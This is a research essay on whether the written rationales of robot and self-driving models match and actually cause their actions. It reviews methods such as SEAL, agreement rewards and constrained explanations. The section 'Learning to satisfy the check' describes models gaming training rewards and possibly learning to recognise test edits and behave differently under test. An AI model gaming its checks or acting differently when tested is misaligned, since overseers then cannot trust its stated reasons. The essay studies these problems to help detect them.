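The table compares SEAL with the same policy without the check, after training on the largest of three datasets. Each task had 50 trials.

| Test | Without the check | SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Instructions reworded | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
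| New camera viewpoint and background | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar skills | 38% | 53% |

On familiar tasks, SEAL succeeded 94 to 97 per cent of the time, depending on the training data. When viewpoints changed, it succeeded 45 per cent of the time, about 17 points above the next-best method, a policy that acts without writing a plan.

SEAL can only choose among the actions that the policy proposes. In one test with a changed viewpoint, the plan-writing policy succeeded at putting a bowl in a drawer only 2 per cent of the time. SEAL raised this to 32 per cent, but the policy without a plan succeeded 72 per cent of the time. SEAL also did not improve results on new combinations of skills when the policy had trained on the smallest dataset.

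More samples don't fully solve this problem, because the judge makes mistakes too. Suppose it accepts 90 per cent of the sequences that achieve the step and 10 per cent of those that fail. If 30 per cent of the proposed sequences achieve the step, an accepted one is right 79 per cent of the time. In a harder scene where only 5 per cent achieve it, this drops to 32 per cent. Ten independent samples then have a 78 per cent chance of including at least one that the judge accepts, but an accepted sequence is usually wrong.

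Wu and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, where the copies used to predict each outcome behave just like the world the robot acts in. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy, and prediction errors would let some bad sequences through.

A real robot that executes only approved sequences would wait longer than SEAL's reported average delay suggests, because it could not move until at least one check had finished. Each GPT-4o check takes 7 to 10 seconds, while SEAL averaged 347 milliseconds per step of movement with ten samples and 147 milliseconds with one. The average is lower because the checks run in the background while the policy continues with other samples, and the delay is spread over many movements. A robot arm at a table can wait for a check, but a delivery robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second would cover more than 10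 metres in that time.

SEAL makes the action match the text, which helps only if the text is right. Suppose the delivery robot's text is "The crossing is clear, so I am driving on", although a pedestrian is stepping out. If nine of its ten proposed paths stop and one drives on, SEAL will choose the one that drives on. Foutter and colleagues' planner sometimes reacted properly to painted hazards without clearly identifying them in its text, and a filter like SEAL could have discarded some of those reactions.

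A match also does not show that the text caused the network to propose the action, because the network may have proposed it from the images alone. And a path that stops at the kerb satisfies "stop at the kerb" whether or not the pedestrian was the reason for stopping.

Another approach strengthens the influence of language on each action. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) tests robot policies on instructions that conflict with the task they learned to do in a scene. OpenVLA-OFT carried out such instructions only 0.4 per cent of the time. The proposed remedy amplifies the difference that language makes to the action, and with it π0.5 completed the familiar task less often. The method deals with instructions from a person. If it were applied to a robot's own rationale, it would also give more influence to a rationale that was wrong.

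### Rewarding agreement in training

Engineers who have weeks to work on the problem can try to make mismatches rarer. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, describes a driving model that is rewarded when its text and path agree. Software labels the planned path's speed and steering, identifies the manoeuvre described in the text, and compares the two using fixed rules. The reward is 1 if speed and steering both match and 0 otherwise. Text without a recognisable decision also gets 0, so the model can't increase its reward by writing vaguely, as Foutter and colleagues' planner could.

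Another reward came from a judge model, which scored the text from 0 to 5 for how well it matched a reference text about the same drive. The researchers tried several combinations on a version with half a billion parameters:

| Training | Path error (m) | Text quality (0–5) | Text and path agree | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for text quality | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
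| Rewards for text quality and agreement | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Rewards for text quality, agreement and safety | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Training with rewards for both text quality and agreement raised agreement by 37 per cent and reduced path error by 9.4 per cent compared with supervised training. The lower path error is a good sign because it means the model did not earn the agreement reward just by rewriting its text to fit unchanged paths. Because the judge also rewarded text close to the reference, some of the paths probably moved towards the text.

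The agreement reward depends only on the manoeuvre, so if the car slows down, "slowing for a pedestrian" and "slowing for a red light" get the same reward. The judge compares the stated reason with a reference account of how a person drove, not with the causes of the model's own decision.

### Training a model to revise its plan

In *Counterfactual VLA*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model to criticise its plan before acting on it. The model first writes a timed list of manoeuvres for the next 6.4 seconds, such as keeping its speed and then braking. It can then write what would go wrong if the car followed this list, revise it and output a path.

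The model learned this from examples rather than a reward. The researchers ran an earlier version and selected scenes where its path improved when they gave it the correct manoeuvres. A larger model then explained why the original manoeuvres were worse than the human driver's. The larger model already had the better answer when it wrote these explanations, so the training text again consists of post-hoc rationales.

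The finished model had 17.6 per cent less path error than a version that outputs only a path, and collisions fell by up to 20.5 per cent. The critical reasoning contributed less to this than the headline suggests. The researchers sampled six paths per scene and measured both the best of them and the average:

| Version | Error of the best path (m) | Average error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvres without criticism | 0.841 | 1.622 |
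| Same, with more training on the selected scenes | 0.791 | 1.504 |
| Criticism when the model opts for it (15% of scenes) | 0.765 | 1.561 |
| Same model, criticism blocked | 0.790 | 1.489 |
| Same model, criticism forced in every scene | 0.932 | 2.114 |
| Manoeuvres without criticism, correct ones supplied | 0.483 | 0.997 |

When the researchers blocked the criticism, the model kept about two-thirds of its improvement in the best path, and its average error was lower than with the criticism. Extra training on the selected scenes without any critical text achieved almost as much. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on hard scenes.

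Forcing the model to criticise every plan made its driving much worse, because it also revised plans that were already good. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* recommends reserving such reflection for difficult scenes because it takes time. The worse driving is a stronger reason to do so.

In the last row of the table, supplying the correct manoeuvres cut the error by more than 40 per cent, so the path depends on the written manoeuvres. This doesn't show that the criticism is faithful. To test that, an engineer would have to replace "the pedestrian will enter the lane" with a different criticism and check whether the model revises its manoeuvres differently.

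### Learning to satisfy the check

A check becomes a weaker test once it is used as a training reward. When NVIDIA rewarded a driving model only for the quality of its text, the model learned to write what the judge preferred. The judge's score rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but agreement between the text and the driving path fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

A reward for agreement between the text and the path can go wrong in a less visible way. The network can earn it by basing the path on the text, as the designers intend, or by generating both from the images and ego state and getting better at making them match. The second method may even be easier to learn, because many of these networks can already plan well without the text. Both methods earn the same reward, whether it comes from NVIDIA's rules or from a critic such as Foutter and colleagues' Pinocchio.

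High agreement after training therefore doesn't show whether the text affects the model's decisions. When Manalu and colleagues tested an Alpamayo-R1 model, contradicting its text changed its path far less than blanking its cameras did. Their model may not have had the same training as the versions in NVIDIA's table, but the result shows that the text can have much less influence than the camera input, which an agreement score can miss.

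The best protection is to keep one kind of test out of training and use it to judge the result. An engineer who rewards agreement between the rationale and the robot's path should test the trained robot by inserting contrary decisions into the rationale, with paraphrases as a control. If the training worked as intended, the contrary decisions will shift the path further than they did before training.

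She could instead reward the robot for following contrary text, but a robot that learns to drive on whenever its text is "I am driving on" will do so even when the text is wrong and a pedestrian is in front of it. She can avoid this by training only on scenes where either decision would be safe. The network might also learn to recognise inserted text and follow it only in tests, and she would need a different kind of edit to detect that.

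### Making the action depend on the text

A change in design can force a network to use its text, which training only encourages. In the strictest design, the part that generates the path receives only the text, so the text must be detailed enough to steer by. Peng and colleagues use timed manoeuvres, which guide the path in more detail than a single label, but their model still receives the images and could use them to override the text.

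Once the delivery robot has written "yield", a separate controller could reject every path that enters the crossing, so that the word determines whether the robot stops. The robot would perform worse whenever it wrote the wrong word, because the rest of the network could no longer correct the mistake. The stated reason could also still be false, because the controller would enforce "yield" but would not check "because a pedestrian was about to cross".

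*dVLM-AD* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving model that starts with a form full of blanks and fills them in over several passes, so each blank can draw on all the others. Most language models write from left to right, so their text can't take account of a path they haven't generated yet. The form's headings are fixed, so the model can't skip its reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, a conventional model followed a request to leave out the reasoning and planned an unsafe path past a red light.

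The stated manoeuvre matched the path 9 per cent better than in a conventional model, and a score based on human ratings rose by 6 per cent in rare and difficult scenes. But the form also caused a new kind of error, because it had three blanks for the manoeuvre. The model could write "right lane change" where "keep lane" was correct because the longer phrase filled the space. Ma and colleagues fixed this by letting the model shorten a blank.

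This design doesn't force the action to pass through the rationale, because each can influence the other. If the model settles on a path early, it can adjust the stated manoeuvre to fit, which improves agreement between the two without making the text a cause of the path. The form does make the text easy to test, because an engineer can write "accelerate" into the blank for the manoeuvre, have the model fill in the rest, and compare the resulting path with the one for "decelerate".

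Fixed forms also limit which reasons a robot can give. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* warns that such forms can produce needless reasoning in simple scenes and leave out too much in complicated negotiations. If the delivery robot's form has blanks only for an object and a manoeuvre, the robot can't give "the cyclist waved me across" as its reason.

### Letting the text name only what the decision used

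A rationale can also come from a restricted list of factors. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, using software that recognises emotions in pictures of faces. The software gives each facial muscle movement, such as raising the cheeks, a number between 0 and 1, and predicts the emotion from these numbers alone. A small language model then writes the explanation.

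During training, the software set the number for one movement at a time to zero. The prediction had to change if the researchers' causal graph listed that movement as a cause of the emotion, and stay the same if it didn't.

Training made the predictions depend on the right movements, but the explanations remained unfaithful. When the researchers removed a movement that mattered, the language model dropped it from its explanation only 6 per cent of the time. It had learned which movements usually occur together and went on naming them. The researchers then constrained its wording by adjusting the score of the word for each movement k:

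adjustment = β × min(zₖ − 0.5, 0)

Here zₖ is the movement's number and β sets the constraint's strength. A movement at 0.5 or above has no penalty, while one at 0 has a penalty of β/2, which makes its name very unlikely to appear. With the constraint, the explanation dropped the removed movement 62 per cent of the time. Huynh and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to movements that the explanation hadn't named in the first place.

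This constraint keeps movements that the software doesn't detect out of the explanation, but it still allows movements that are present and irrelevant. One typical explanation attributes happiness to a dropped jaw, raised lip corners and pressed lips, although the researchers' standard pattern for happiness contains only raised cheeks and raised lip corners. Similarly, a delivery robot could cite a visible pedestrian who had nothing to do with its stop. Its developers should base the penalty on how much each factor changed the action, not on whether the factor was present.

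The restriction reduced accuracy modestly. In a test on recognising pain, where a published formula specifies the relevant movements, training raised the overlap between the movements the software relied on and those in the formula from 0.08 to 0.57. The software's ability to tell faces in pain from other faces, measured on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.83 to 0.79. The constrained wording also worked less well with another language model, which more often produced an empty explanation.

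A wrong list of causes is a bigger risk. When the researchers scrambled their causal graph, training made the software follow the scrambled version. If the delivery robot's designers forgot to list ice, the robot might learn to ignore ice, or it might encode ice in the number for another factor, such as "obstacle". It would then cite an obstacle when it slowed for ice. A restricted list should therefore include "no listed cause", which the robot uses when changing each listed factor doesn't change its action.

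### Matching the response to the failure

The three time columns correspond to overriding an action, to approving one or taking over, and to finding a fault afterwards.

| What went wrong | A second or two | About half a minute | Days or weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text mentions something that isn't there | Withhold the text, and replace a risky action with a safe fallback | Correct the text before choosing an action, or ask the operator | Repair the detector or the training text |
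| The text and the action disagree | Take the more cautious option, if it is safe at that spot | Try other actions if the text fits the scene, otherwise ask the operator | Reward agreement, then test with contrary text |
| The action is right but the stated cause is false | Keep the action and withhold the text | Show the cause from the log, such as a localization fault | Repair the fault and whatever generated the false reason |
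| The text fits the action but doesn't influence it | Label the text "unverified" | Have the operator decide from the picture and the path | Make the action depend on the text, or stop presenting the text as a reason |
| The text leaves out a cause | Label the text "may be incomplete" | Show the other factors that the robot detected | Add the missing factor to the list and test again |
| Nobody has tested the check in these conditions | Label the text "unverified" and rely on safeguards that don't use it | Run a different kind of check | Measure the check's error rates in these conditions |
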